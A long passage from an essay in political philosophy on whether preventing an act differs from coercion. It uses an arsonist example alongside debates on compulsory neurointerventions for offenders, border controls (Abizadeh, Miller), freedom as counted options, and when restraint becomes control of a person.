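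The scale helps classify the hold. If the man cannot move his arms at all, the woman frustrates his will. If he stops struggling only to avoid pain, as in a come-along hold, she bends it. If she drags him backwards down the lane, she also replaces his will as far as his legs are concerned, since they go where she wants, though in Aquinas's terms he still wills to go the other way.

The table adds three ways of disabling the arsonist to the gate, the hold and the gun.

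| What the woman does | Does he still want to burn the house? | Effect on his will |
|---|---|---|
| Aims a gun at him | Yes, but he wants more to stay alive | Bends it |
| Locks the gate | Yes | Frustrates it, if he tries to get in |
| Pins his arms | Yes | Frustrates it |
| Takes away his petrol | Yes | Frustrates it |
| Sedates him | He wants nothing while he is unconscious | Suspends it |
| Gives him a drug that removes the urge | No | Replaces it |

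Taking the man's petrol affects his will in much the same way as locking the gate. He still has the same purpose and can try to buy more. Whether the woman has to twist the can out of his hand or takes it from his shed while he is out makes a difference to what she does to his body and property, but not to what he wants.

### Sedation and the removal of an urge

The woman suspends the man's will when she sedates him to stop him from burning the house. It would be misleading to call him frustrated while he sleeps, because he is not trying to burn it. He also has not chosen differently or adopted another aim, and he will probably want what he wanted before when he wakes up.

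Aquinas says that when desire has driven someone mad and he has completely lost the use of reason, what he does is neither voluntary nor involuntary. The same seems true of what an unconscious man fails to do. At midnight, the arsonist leaves the house unburnt neither willingly nor against his will. But at ten o'clock he intended to burn it at midnight, and the woman frustrated that intention by putting him to sleep. If he resisted the needle, she also acted against the will he had then.

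A drug that removes the urge to attack works differently. The man stays awake, and he goes home because he wants to. According to Aquinas, a man who acts out of fear still dislikes what he is doing, so he acts partly against his will. A man who gives in to a desire does not, because his will has changed and he now wants what he previously rejected. Aquinas also allows that physical changes in the body can rouse desires without making acts involuntary, so he would apparently have to say that the drugged man goes home voluntarily.

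However, he was not writing about people who deliberately change each other's desires. We can't tell from the man's going home voluntarily whether the woman was entitled to make him want to. If she gave him new wishes without his agreement, his later contentment is part of what she did to him and can't justify it.

There is also a case for the drug. Locke writes that a violent passion can carry off a person's thoughts as a hurricane carries off his body, and that he is a free agent again once his mind regains the power to stop this. A compulsive fire-setter who hates his urges and cannot resist them might therefore become freer by taking the drug. But the arsonist with a grudge against his neighbour has thought about what he wants, bad as it is, so the woman would be removing one of his purposes rather than an obstacle to them.

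### Compulsory brain interventions for offenders

Philosophers have discussed this kind of replacement mostly in connection with criminal punishment. *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders* (2025) defines neurointerventions as procedures that act physically, chemically or biologically on the brain to make offending less likely. In Europe and the United States, some sex offenders already receive drugs that suppress their testosterone to pre-adolescent levels. The article also cites reports that transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current into the brain through scalp electrodes, has reduced aggression in forensic settings.

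Authorities have often offered such drugs as a condition of early release, so most of the debate was about whether a prisoner can freely agree to take them. In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Thomas Douglas (2014) asked why the prisoner's agreement should be necessary, since nobody asks him to agree to prison. To make the comparison fair, Douglas imagined "minimal incarceration", which severely restricts prisoners' movement and company but is otherwise no more dangerous than life outside, and protects their access to education, lawyers and politics. If a crime can make someone liable to a long period of minimal incarceration, opponents of compulsory treatment need to explain why it cannot make him liable to a safe injection.

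They might answer that the right to bodily integrity is harder to lose than the right to move about. Douglas tests this with two women who each carry a new strain of Ebola. The only way to stop Jill from infecting others is to quarantine her for three months, while Jane must be injected with a drug that will not cure her. Both refuse. Douglas's intuition is that quarantining Jill requires at least as much justification as injecting Jane, but he relies only on the weaker claim that injecting Jane is not clearly harder to justify than quarantining Jill.

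Douglas also considers whether injecting a person threatens his agency more than confining him does, and distinguishes two kinds of threat. A communicative threat expresses the view that someone is not an agent, or that his agency does not matter. A causal threat reduces his agency. Douglas argues that confinement can be either kind of threat too. Someone who regards a man as a dangerous animal could inject him or cage him for that reason, and both drugs and solitary confinement can damage a mind.

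A critic could reply that a prisoner becomes depressed by thinking about his situation, while a drug bypasses his thoughts. Douglas answers that the monotony of prison may also affect the brain directly. This weakens the contrast, but the injections he set out to discuss, unlike prison, are meant to change the offender's mind. Douglas acknowledges this difference and leaves open whether people have a right to mental integrity that would rule out such injections.

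Elizabeth Shaw objected that a compulsory mind-altering injection conveys that the offender's moral motivation is so poor that it must be "directly re-engineered". She argued that even flogging engages his agency as it is, by giving him a reason not to reoffend or by responding to his free choice to do wrong. In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas (2016) replied that this objection concerns the mind, not the body, that the message might be true, and that imprisonment may convey that the offender is unfit to live in society, which is no more respectful.

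Shaw contrasts bending a will with replacing it. This contrast gives a reason to think the drug is worse in one respect than the threat, but it applies less easily to physical prevention. A locked gate gives the arsonist no reason to become a better neighbour. It neither engages nor changes his agency, so someone who shares Shaw's concern could still prefer the gate to the drug.

She also described a man called Joe, who lives in a remote cottage and has an illness that makes him black out unpredictably while driving. She thinks the authorities should ban him from driving rather than forcibly inject him with a drug that would keep him conscious at the wheel. Douglas agrees, but points out that a driving ban restricts Joe much less than prison would. The case therefore supports preferring a modest external restriction to a forced injection, but doesn't show that long confinement would also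 be preferable.

The little evidence that Shaw cites about patients' own preferences is hard to interpret. In one study, Swiss psychiatric patients hospitalized in 1981 tended to prefer seclusion or physical restraint to compulsory treatment. Douglas replies that the drugs of the time had worse side effects, and that seclusion may have taken little extra freedom from patients who were already in hospital. He also suggests that they may have objected to the treatment's effect on their minds rather than its intrusion into their bodies. That explanation would answer an argument about bodily integrity, but it would support the view that people especially dislike having others alter their minds.

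Another critic, Barn (2016), argued in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?* that Douglas's comparison depends on the claims that imprisoning people without their consent is justified and that forcing prison on them is not meaningfully different from forcing medical treatment on them. She imagined a "medical curfew", a drug that makes a released offender sleep from six in the evening until six in the morning so that he cannot return to the gangs and drugs of his old night life. She thought that if the justification for prison also justifies this curfew, we should doubt whether prison is justified.

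Douglas denied that his argument has this consequence. He thinks it plausible that the curfew threatens agency more than minimal incarceration does, because it intentionally interferes with the offender's mind and prevents him from exercising his agency. This seems right. A man locked in his room for the same twelve hours could read, phone his sister, or write to a judge to complain. The sleeping man can do none of these things, although neither man can go out.

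Douglas holds only that if minimal incarceration is permissible, the bodily intrusion of an injection does not make compulsory treatment impermissible, which is a narrower conclusion than his critics sometimes suggest. He notes that brain stimulation through the scalp might hardly intrude on the body, and compares it with waking someone by turning on a light. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) also describes such stimulation as a minimal physical interference, but warns that it can significantly affect a person's empathy, emotions and behaviour. The stimulation may therefore infringe a right to mental integrity under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although there is too little research and case law to know how far that right extends.

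*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) sets out a possible reason why a right to mental integrity might rule out compulsory treatment but not prison, even though prison often harms people's mental health. The authorities intend the mental effects of a neurointervention but merely foresee those of prison, and intended interference may be more objectionable. In *Neurointerventions*, Vallentyne discusses a similar argument by Birks and Buyx that compulsory neurointerventions are wrong to some degree because they intentionally interfere with mental states of the offender that are not themselves bad.

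Imprisonment often aims at rehabilitation too, so intention alone does not distinguish it from drugs. A prison teacher intends to change how his pupils think. The difference is that they can disagree with him, whereas someone injected with a drug cannot argue with its effects on his brain. Birks and Buyx's argument also depends on what the drug changes. Suppressing testosterone may remove a man's desire for his wife as well as his desire to assault strangers. A drug that removed only the urge to burn down occupied houses would not interfere with any mental state worth protecting, so their argument would give no reason against it.

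Altering a mind may not always be worse than confining a body. Many people would rather lose one violent urge than spend ten years in a cell, and they might be right. But replacing a person's will can make the authorities' mistakes harder to discover. Suppose the woman had mistaken the neighbour's brother, who was carrying petrol to the generator, for the arsonist. If she had locked him up, he could have protested with his beliefs and values intact. If she had given him a drug that changed what he cared about, he might never have objected, and she could have taken his silence as proof that she was right.

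### Against his will

Someone might argue that the gate, the hold and the cell do not override the arsonist's will, because force cannot change what a person wills. Lucas's definition of force, which Anderson quotes, suggests a reply, because stopping a man "in spite of all his efforts" is close to what we ordinarily mean by stopping him "against his will".

Something can happen against a person's will without changing it. When a newspaper reports that kidnappers held a woman against her will, the phrase fits because she wanted to leave the whole time. If she had come to enjoy their company and wanted to stay, like the man in Locke's locked room, we would hesitate to use the phrase, even though the door was still locked.

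A defender of the pressure account can accept that the woman acts against the arsonist's will by locking the gate, and still hold that coercing him would require getting him to will something else. This is a coherent use of the word "coerce". But the defender can't say that prevention is harmless to the will because it works only on the body, since holding someone's body where he does not want it to be is an ordinary way of acting against his will.

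Lucas's test is less helpful when someone changes what a person wants. If the arsonist struggles while the woman injects him with the drug that removes his urge, she is using force on him then, but the next morning he doesn't try to burn anything, so she has nothing to frustrate. If she had slipped the drug into his beer, the test would have missed it, as it misses a hidden sedative. Yet she would have interfered with his will more deeply than by locking him out. Garnett's idea of subjection to a foreign will covers both shaping a person's preferences and physically obstructing him.

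## What a person loses when one option is closed

The arsonist at the locked gate has lost the option of burning the house, but he can still go home, go to the tavern or look for work in another town. People who defend prevention often say that losing one option among so many does little harm. Whether they are right depends on what we think he has lost. If it is freedom, we might count the things he can still do. If it is autonomy, which for the legal philosopher Joseph Raz means being the author of one's own life, the number of remaining options might matter less than the fact that someone else chose which one to remove.

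### Counting options

Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed Hobbes's idea that liberty is the absence of physical obstacles. As Garnett (2022) explains, they hold that a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents him from making. Theorists of this kind commonly count only obstacles that other people create. On that view, the woman's gate makes the arsonist less free, but a tree that falls across the lane does not.

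Steiner agrees with Hobbes that threats do not reduce anyone's liberty. A mugger's victim can still keep her wallet, since she would have it even after he had stabbed her. On this view, the woman who locks the gate removes one of the arsonist's options, but she would remove none by aiming a gun at him.

Carter and Kramer, like J. P. Day before them, think this overlooks combinations of acts. Garnett gives the example of someone who is free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but cannot do both because the two places are far away in opposite directions. Similarly, the mugger's victim can no longer both keep her wallet and stay unhurt.

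Suppose the arsonist might do three things: light the fire tonight, go to the tavern afterwards, and go to market in the morning. He can do or not do each of them, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The table shows how many remain after each of several actions the woman might take, assuming that if the gun is loaded, she will kill him as soon as he lights the fire.

| What the woman does | Combinations with a fire | Combinations without a fire | Total |
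|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Aims a loaded gun | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Locks the gate | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Drugs him until morning | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Puts him in a cell for a week | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Aims an empty gun | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The loaded gun removes three combinations because a dead man can't go to the tavern or to market. He can still light the fire and die, but the gate removes that combination too. With *n* further acts instead of two, the gun would leave 2ⁿ + 1 combinations and the gate 2ⁿ, so the difference would always be one combination.

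By this measure, a credible threat of immediate death takes away almost exactly as much of a man's freedom as a locked gate does. Someone who objects to such threats because they reduce freedom therefore can't treat the gate as harmless. A milder threat takes away less freedom. If the woman threatened only to break his window, he could light the fire and still go to both the tavern and the market, though not with his window intact.

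The count treats burning down a house with a family in it as an option like any other. One could give more weight to valuable combinations, but the arsonist's wishes must not affect the count, because a virtuous person remains free to do wrong even if he never wants to. Garnett calls this commitment preference neutrality. It implies that the arsonist loses the same four combinations whether he is standing outside the locked gate or is at home with a cold and never learns that the woman has locked it.

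### Coercion that closes nothing

The empty gun removes no combinations, yet the man who drops his matches because of it seems to have lost some freedom. Garnett uses a longer case of this kind to argue that freedom must include the absence of both coercion and prevention. A woman implants a chip in a man's heart that will kill him if she presses a button, and uses it to make him do whatever she wants. After five years the chip breaks, but neither of them knows, and he obeys her for another five years.

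If only prevention reduces freedom, the chip's failure freed the man completely, because from then on he could have disobeyed her unharmed. Garnett finds this implausible, because the man still shines her shoes to avoid instant death and is as much subject to her will as before.

A defender of the prevention view might reply that the man's ignorance now prevents him from disobeying. Kramer accepts that ignorance can reduce freedom if it is difficult to overcome. A prisoner who doesn't know the code for a combination lock may be unfree to open it, and if someone has hidden the code in his cell, his freedom depends on how likely he is to find it. But the man with the chip could learn the truth by disobeying once. Kramer also discusses Kathy, whose kidnapper has accidentally left her shed unlocked. She thinks the door is locked and never tries the handle. Kramer says she is free to leave but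 fails to use her freedom. By the same reasoning, the man with the chip is free to disobey.

Kramer could accept this result and say that the man suffers a terrible wrong other than a loss of freedom. Garnett answers that we would then need another name for what the man suffers in all ten years. He thinks the name matters less than recognizing two separate evils, "blocked opportunities and interpersonal subjection". This part of his argument holds even if Kramer uses the word "freedom" only for the absence of prevention.

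In Garnett's other case, someone secretly uses a chip in another person's brain to change what he wants, making him 99 per cent likely to choose an option he would almost certainly have rejected. Carter and Kramer both say that hypnosis or brainwashing can reduce freedom. Garnett argues that they aren't entitled to say so in this case, because wanting one thing does not in general prevent a person from doing another. Someone who prefers apples can still take an orange. It makes no difference that another person caused the preference, since she might have caused it by giving him good reasons, and nobody thinks that persuading someone removes his options.

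Similarly, a drug that removes the arsonist's urge to burn things leaves all eight combinations open to him, but he no longer thinks of setting fire to his neighbour's house. If the loss of options were the only objection to stopping him, the drug would be the least objectionable of the woman's methods, and the locked gate would be worse. Few people would accept that, so the number of options he loses can't be all that matters about prevention.

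It is less clear how Garnett's two evils apply to the gate. In the 2022 paper, the evil of prevention is having obstacles put in one's way, so the gate seems only to block an opportunity. But in 2018 he said that physically obstructing a person can subject him to a foreign will. The two papers are compatible if one obstruction can both block opportunities and subject a person to a foreign will. The cell seems to do both, since the man has lost nearly all his opportunities and spends the week where the woman has decided to put him.

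### Abizadeh on borders

The most direct dispute about prevention and autonomy began with national borders. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argued that a democratic state may not close its borders without giving foreigners a say in the decision. He reasoned that a democracy must justify its use of coercive power to everyone subject to it, which requires letting them take part in the political process, and that border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion.

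The argument depends on what coercion does to autonomy. Abizadeh takes from Raz three conditions that a person must meet to live autonomously:

- *Mental capacities*: he can form projects of his own and pursue them.
- *Adequate options*: he has an adequate range of valuable options, though not necessarily as many as possible, or any particular one.
- *Independence*: he is free from subjection to another person's will through coercion or manipulation.

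Coercion sometimes damages a person's mental capacities or leaves him too few options, but Abizadeh claims that it always invades the person's independence. He thinks this explains why it matters whether a person or an unpreventable natural disaster has closed off an option, and why a slave lacks autonomy even if his master allows him plenty of worthwhile things to do.

Abizadeh counts both threats and direct force as coercion. One of his examples is an officer who forcibly holds someone back from "carrying out a murderous act". On his account, the woman's gate and her hold are both coercive, as long as they are intentional acts that would normally stop the man from doing something he could otherwise have done.

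He also distinguishes being subject to coercion from actually being coerced. A prisoner who has no wish to leave and one who breaks the locks and escapes are both subject to coercion, although the state has not successfully coerced either of them to stay. Similarly, American border controls subject four groups of foreigners to coercion: people whom guards physically turn back, people who stay away for fear of punishment, people who cross illegally, and people who never wanted to come. The state owes all of them a justification. Successful coercion matters for a different reason, because it normally excuses or justifies what a person did as a result.

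This distinction would help with the arsonist who stays in bed with his cold. The locked gate subjects him to coercion but does not coerce him, because it makes no difference to what he does. Abizadeh can say this without claiming that the man needs an excuse for staying in bed.

### Miller's restaurant, island and neighbour

David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* that a state may restrict foreigners' freedom by keeping them out without undermining their autonomy, and that it therefore doesn't owe them a democratic say. His reply, which Nguyen (2014) describes in detail in *The Debate of Immigration*, rests on a distinction between forcing someone to do a specific thing and preventing them from doing one. Miller imagines a state that surrounds itself with a barrier nobody can cross without permission. He thinks the state doesn't coerce the people who arrive at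 the barrier, but only prevents them from entering.

Miller supports the distinction with an example. Peter wants to take Jane to a Thai restaurant. She says she won't go there with him but will go to any other restaurant. She has ruled out dinner with her at that restaurant, which he wanted, but he can still choose among many other options. It would be absurd to say that she has invaded his independence, so ruling out an option isn't enough to invade it.

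Miller also imagines a landowner who threatens to have anyone shot who sets foot on his remote Scottish island. Hardly any of the people he threatens have ever thought of going there. Miller calls this coercion hypothetical, because a person would face it only if he decided to do a certain thing. He thinks such coercion has no bearing on people's autonomy when it concerns things they would never consider doing.

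The third example is an obnoxious neighbour who keeps trying to enter Miller's house. Miller shuts the door and, if the neighbour persists, calls the police to take him away. The police coerce the neighbour when they remove him, but Miller doesn't coerce him by refusing to let him in, since the neighbour can still do anything else he likes. Miller accepts that he needs a justification for keeping the neighbour out, but denies that the neighbour has any right to help decide the rules about who may enter people's houses.

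This last example is close to the case of the woman's gate, and it shows the appeal of Miller's view. Most people lock their doors every night without thinking they are coercing everyone outside. But because Miller sorts cases mainly by their aim, the landowner's threat to have trespassers shot also counts as prevention, like the woman's threat to shoot the arsonist. She would be coercing the arsonist if she ordered him at gunpoint to walk to the police station and confess.

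Someone who accepts the pressure account can't use Miller's argument as it stands to show that the gate isn't coercive, because the same argument would imply that the gun isn't coercive either.

### Hayek on laws that people can avoid

Miller's idea of hypothetical coercion resembles Hayek's claim that a law against murder doesn't really coerce people, because they can avoid breaking it. Hayek also required the law to be general and impartial, and the penalty to be roughly predictable.

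Every conditional threat is avoidable in this sense, because it is meant to get a person to avoid the harm by complying. A robber's victim can hand over his money to avoid being stabbed. Besides his own objection to Hayek, Abizadeh cites a counterexample by Ronald Hamowy, one of Hayek's libertarian critics. Suppose someone threatens to kill a man if he buys anything from a certain shop. Hayek's argument implies that this is not coercion as long as the man can shop elsewhere.

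The conditions would not exclude organized crime either. Suppose a gang announces that it will rob everyone who uses the forest road after dark, always taking exactly half their money. A traveller who knows the rule can predict the loss and avoid it by going the long way round. But if he does, the gang has clearly controlled his journey by threatening him.

Miller himself had made this objection to Hayek. In a passage from 1989 that Abizadeh quotes, Miller wrote that someone who obeys a law to escape the penalty has still been coerced, and that the best evidence is that the threat "altered" the person's behaviour. This seems hard to reconcile with exempting the landowner's threat, at least when a walker who would have visited the island stays away for fear of being shot.

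Hayek was right that predictability matters. A man who knows that the gate is always locked can make other plans, which he could not do if his neighbours might lock him in at any moment. Predictability makes a restriction less disruptive, but a restriction can still coerce a person who has learned to live with it.

### Adequate options or independence

Miller could concede that some prevention is coercive in the ordinary sense and still deny that it invades autonomy. Lamond held a similar view, that particular instances of coercion can leave a person's autonomy unharmed if the person still has an adequate range of options. Abizadeh thinks Lamond was mistaken because autonomy requires independence as well as adequate options, and he accuses Miller of reducing independence to having adequate options.

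Abizadeh agrees that Jane does not coerce Peter by refusing to eat at the Thai restaurant. But she leaves him enough options and doesn't threaten him with force, so the example can't show whether force makes a difference. Abizadeh therefore changes the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes to the restaurant. Peter can still choose any other restaurant, but Jane now plainly seems to be coercing him.

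His other example is a happy servant. Her enlightened master gives her an adequate range of worthwhile options, and she doesn't want to leave his protection, but he will have her beaten if she tries. Abizadeh says the threat coerces her and invades her independence, however content she is. The table compares these cases with Miller's and adds a prisoner in a cell.

| Case | Enough valuable options left? | Force used or threatened? | Verdict by Miller's test | Verdict by Abizadeh's test |
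|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane won't eat at the Thai restaurant | Yes | No | Not coercion | Not coercion |
| Jane will kill Peter if he eats there | Yes | Yes | Prevention | Coercion |
| The happy servant | Yes | Yes | Prevention | Coercion |
| The landowner's island | Yes | Yes | Prevention | Coercion |
| The neighbour at the door | Yes | Yes, if he persists | Prevention until the police remove him | Coercion |
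| A prisoner in a cell | No | Yes | Coercion | Coercion |

Abizadeh also uses the servant in his reply about the island. Most people have no interest in landing there, but the servant has no interest in leaving either, and her master still coerces her. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if only obstacles to what a person wants reduced his freedom, he could make himself freer by wanting less. Abizadeh thinks the same is true of independence. Someone might answer that the servant could easily come to want to leave, whereas hardly anyone will ever want to visit the island. Abizadeh replies that he is no more likely to want to murder someone than to land on the island, but he still thinks the law against murder coerces him.

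These examples show that independence requires more than having enough options. Otherwise, Jane could threaten to kill Peter for ordering anything on the menu except a dozen good dishes, and he would be no less the author of his own life. The examples give weaker support to the claim that every use of force invades independence, because in most of them the person using force has no right to use it. Jane may not threaten to kill Peter, and the master may not beat a servant for leaving. Someone who accepts the rights-based account could say that these threats are coercive because carrying them out would seriously wrong the person threatened.

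Abizadeh's separate argument for focusing on force is that a threat of force invades a person's independence because it threatens to use her body for purposes that are not her own. This explains well why the gun, the hold and the cell differ from Jane's refusal to come to dinner, but it fits the gate less well. The woman who locks the arsonist out of his neighbour's garden doesn't use his body for anything, any more than Miller uses his neighbour's body by shutting the front door. Abizadeh's definition of force covers barriers, but his explanation of why force matters applies most clearly to a body that someone holds, hurts or confines.

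He might answer that a locked gate is only as effective as the people who back it up. If the arsonist climbs over, the woman will have to seize him or call someone who will. This is often true, but then the threat to the arsonist's body comes from the force in reserve rather than the gate. A wall so high that nobody needed to guard it would raise the problem again.

Abizadeh answers the point about the neighbour by saying that householders don't have to justify themselves democratically each time they turn someone away. The state has to justify the laws that entitle them to do so, by letting the people subject to those laws take part in making them. Nguyen objects that this doesn't address Miller's point that prevention harms autonomy less than coercion does. The objection is fair, though Abizadeh can reply that he has already used his own examples to argue for independence. He adds that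 Miller would otherwise have to exempt a large part of the law from democratic justification, since so many laws only prohibit things.

### Later criticism

Critics have since considered which option a person loses, as well as how many remain. Nguyen observes that losing the chance to live in a country with far better prospects isn't comparable to losing a choice of restaurant. A woman separated from her husband by a border may have thousands of other options, but none replaces living with him. Abizadeh allows for this, since he would also count a threat as coercive if it eliminated an option fundamental to a person's life plan. He proposes giving more say over border policy to foreigners for whom entry is more important. So even someone who cares only about options can't settle the matter by asking, as Miller does, whether enough others remain.

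Nguyen also points out a strange consequence of the idea of hypothetical coercion. Two states could have identical border laws and guards, but only one would be coercing foreigners if nobody wanted to enter the other. Miller could reply that only the state people want to enter affects anybody's autonomy. But then the other state would start coercing people as soon as they became poor enough to want to go there, even if it changed nothing.

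Mendoza objects to what governments can do under the label of prevention. In 1994, the United States began a strategy called "prevention through deterrence", which aimed to make illegal entry so difficult and dangerous that people would not try it. Many still tried, crossing deserts, rivers and mountains. He cites the migration scholar Wayne Cornelius, who counted at least 3,218 deaths among people trying to cross the Mexican border between 1995 and 2004. Under Miller's distinction, the state only denied these people one option and left them others, such as staying at home, so it needed less justification than it would for coercion.

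Mendoza raises a similar worry about detention. He reports that about 400,000 people a year pass through immigration detention in the United States, and that their cases take more than a year on average. A defender of Miller's view could point out that detainees may leave at any time if they stop contesting their deportation. But many have good claims to asylum, and some are citizens whom officials have detained by mistake. Detainees lack the protections that criminal defendants have, such as a right to a lawyer and a speedy trial. Mendoza concludes that the law should treat detention and deportation as coercive for procedural purposes.

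Mendoza's argument doesn't refute Miller's distinction between prevention and coercion. Miller accepts that prevention requires some justification and gradually becomes coercion as it closes off more options, and he could insist on lawyers and hearings for everyone in detention. But Mendoza shows what can go wrong when people judge a restriction only by the act it is meant to stop. Detaining a woman to keep her out of a country also keeps her from working, visiting her family and going for a walk.

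Edward Hall criticizes Miller's example of an uncrossable barrier in *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024). He argues that even if such a barrier would not coerce anyone, it doesn't follow that closing borders is "properly" preventative, because most of what states do to close their borders is coercive, such as intercepting boats, detaining people and sending them back. He thinks Miller presents an unusual case as if it revealed the essence of the whole practice. Hall also thinks that philosophers who defend border controls tend to assume that people will comply, and so never have to say what a state may do to those who don't.

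His point applies to the woman and her gate. We can easily describe locking it as closing a single option if we assume that the arsonist will then go home. If he fetches a ladder, she must decide whether to hold him, drug him or lock him up somewhere. Someone who defends her conduct as mere prevention must also account for these later steps, which may close off much more than one house.

### What an aggressor loses

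Raz's condition about options requires that a person have an adequate range of valuable ones, and burning down a house to kill the family inside is not a valuable option. If the woman only locks the gate, she therefore takes nothing from the arsonist that counts towards that condition. Miller's argument that prevention can leave autonomy intact is stronger here than in the immigration case he wrote about, because a would-be immigrant usually wants something valuable, such as a safer home or better work.

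This does not hold for all her methods. The gun, like the gate, leaves the man's mental capacities and worthwhile options as they were if he complies. The hold leaves him almost no options, though perhaps only for a minute. The sedative suspends the capacities he needs to form and pursue any project. In the cell he can still think and plan, but for a week he has nothing like an adequate range of things to do. Miller's argument does not support using the sedative or the cell, even if the woman's purpose is the same as in locking the gate.

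Independence is harder to judge. Abizadeh says threats of force invade it "presumptively", even when they are meant to deter murder. He leaves open whether a state can overcome the presumption by making the law democratically. On this view, the woman invades the arsonist's independence whether she uses her gun or her grip, so she needs a justification, and his plan to burn the house easily justifies what she does. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, by contrast, a person's independence extends only as far as is consistent with everyone else's, so stopping the arsonist takes away none of the independence he is entitled to.

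*Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), a blog post on Kant's philosophy, criticizes both Miller and Abizadeh for treating autonomy as something people have before there is any law, and coercion as an intrusion on it. For Kant, people can choose and act freely alongside one another only where law restrains each of them, so the power to coerce is part of what makes their freedom possible. This is a good reason not to regard the arsonist's loss as something regrettable to weigh against the family's safety. The woman may still owe him an explanation, since she might be mistaken about who he is or use more force than she needs.

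A narrower idea of independence would also make it important who decides which options are worthless. Burning a family alive is clearly a worthless option. But a woman who hides a friend's passport to stop him from joining a monastery may be just as sure that he is losing nothing of value, and she can truthfully say that every other career is still open to him. If adequate options were enough for autonomy, he could complain only that she had misjudged how good his remaining options were. But if independence is a separate condition, he can also complain that the decision was his to make. Abizadeh similarly argues about borders that a state can't legitimately decide which options are valuable to people without hearing from them.

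## When stopping an act becomes control of the person

When the woman locks her neighbour's gate, she only keeps the arsonist out of that house. When she puts him in a cell, she also controls when he eats, whom he talks to and whether he goes to work. People who consider locking the gate harmless may hesitate over the cell, even though both prevent the same fire.

The gate and the cell differ in at least four ways: how many acts she makes impossible, for how long, whether the man must meet a demand before she lets him out, and whether she can go on intervening in his life whenever she likes. These can vary separately, as the table shows.

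| What the woman does | Acts closed off | How long | Must he comply to end it? | Can she intervene again at will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the gate until morning | Burning one house | One night | No | No |
| Locks him in a cell until morning | Nearly all | One night | No | Only until morning |
| Locks him in a cell until he makes a promise | Nearly all | As long as he refuses | Yes | Until she lets him out |
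| Lets him go, but keeps the cell and a key to his house | None for now | Indefinitely | No | Yes |

### How many acts, and for how long

Anderson would judge the woman's power by how far she can, at will, keep the man from "significant ranges of activity". Counting the acts she prevents can mislead, because some acts matter more than others to what else he can do. Suppose the gate to the neighbour's house also leads to the village's only well. By locking it, she prevents only two acts, burning the house and drawing water, but without water the man cannot do much else for long. Anderson similarly argues that a shopkeeper who refuses to serve someone usually causes him only inconvenience, but a person who controls all the local food, water, housing or work can keep him from pursuing most of his other aims.

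Several narrow obstacles can also combine to restrict a person broadly. If the man might burn any house in the village, every householder has a reason to lock his gate. Each locked gate keeps him out of one house, but together they may leave him nowhere to go except the road. If the householders planned this, it would be natural to say they had confined him. Anderson allows that a few people acting together can hold the kind of power that coercers use.

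Time matters partly because a longer restraint prevents more acts. The man would have done little in the minute that the woman holds his arms, but in a year in a cell he misses a harvest, his children's birthdays and perhaps his mother's funeral.

A long restraint can also change the person. Rivera reports that some former prisoners lose the habit of choosing so completely that they try to get back into prison. Others, especially those who went in very young, come to rely on swift punishment to control their own behaviour. Citing the psychologist Craig Haney, she suggests that prison may make some people more likely to commit crimes, because they act on impulse once nobody is watching them. If so, a woman who confined the arsonist for ten years might make him more dangerous once he is released.

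A person under open-ended restraint also cannot plan for its end. One such case is *M. v. Germany*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment published in the German criminal-law journal HRRS. After hearing a psychiatric expert, a German court had found that M. had a serious mental disorder but did not need medical treatment for it, so he did not meet the conditions for a psychiatric hospital. But the court expected him to commit more spontaneous acts of violence and ordered preventive detention. He finished his prison sentence in August 1991 and was still in detention when the European Court ruled in 2009.

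### Defending against an attack and disabling the attacker

Anderson does not count purely defensive measures as coercion, so he agrees with William Edmundson that the weakling who builds up his muscles has not coerced the bully. He thinks the line between thwarting an attack and broadly disabling the attacker matters because it is easier to live peacefully beside neighbours who are ready to defend themselves than beside neighbours who are preparing to attack. He admits that defence can turn into offence during a fight.

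The weakling's case is less clear than it looks, because we know only that the bully no longer finds it appealing to pick on him. If bullying him has become pointless because he can now catch the bully's fist in mid-air, his strength prevents the act, as a locked gate would. But if the bully stays away for fear of a broken nose, the weakling's strength works as a threat. It wouldn't help Anderson to reply that the weakling demands only to be left alone, since the woman with the gun demands only that the man leave the family alone, and on Anderson's account she coerces him. Anderson would be more consistent if he said that the weakling avoids coercing the bully only to the extent that his strength protects him without frightening anyone.

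It is also unclear how the distinction applies when a defence has to continue. Suppose the arsonist comes back every night for a year. If the woman locks the gate each night, he still loses only the chance to burn one house, so repetition alone does not turn defence into control. But if there is no gate and she has to pin his arms from dusk until dawn, she holds him for about half the year. This prevents the same number of attacks, but it also stops him from doing a great many other things.

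Permanent defences differ in the same way. A high fence around the house would keep the man out for good but leave him free to go anywhere else, while a fence around the man would confine him to a few square yards. Disarming him falls somewhere in between. If the woman takes his petrol and matches and makes sure he never gets more, he cannot burn the house, but he also cannot light his stove or run a tractor.

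The woman's aim may remain purely defensive throughout. Anderson uses both aims and techniques to distinguish thwarting from coercion, but here her aim suggests thwarting and her technique suggests coercion, so he needs to say which one decides. Choosing technique would fit better with the rest of his account. He could then say that the woman began by thwarting the man and ended by coercing him, and that she may have been right to do both.

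### "You may leave when you promise"

A cell also allows the woman to get things out of the man. Anderson calls prevention the principal mode of coercion, and he thinks that the power to make someone do a particular act usually comes from the power to prevent many others. The arsonist's second day in the cell shows how this works:

1. While he is in the cell, he cannot work, see his children or go to the tavern.
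2. The woman has the only key, so he can do these things only if she opens the door.
3. She tells him, "You may leave when you promise to sell me your lower field."
4. Promising is now a necessary means to almost everything he wants.
5. He promises.

She has not announced any new penalty, but he gives in because everything he values is on the other side of the door. If she had locked only the neighbour's gate and offered to open it in exchange for the field, the trade would have gained him only access to the house, and he would probably have kept his field. The bargaining power an obstacle gives her depends on how much he wants what is behind it.

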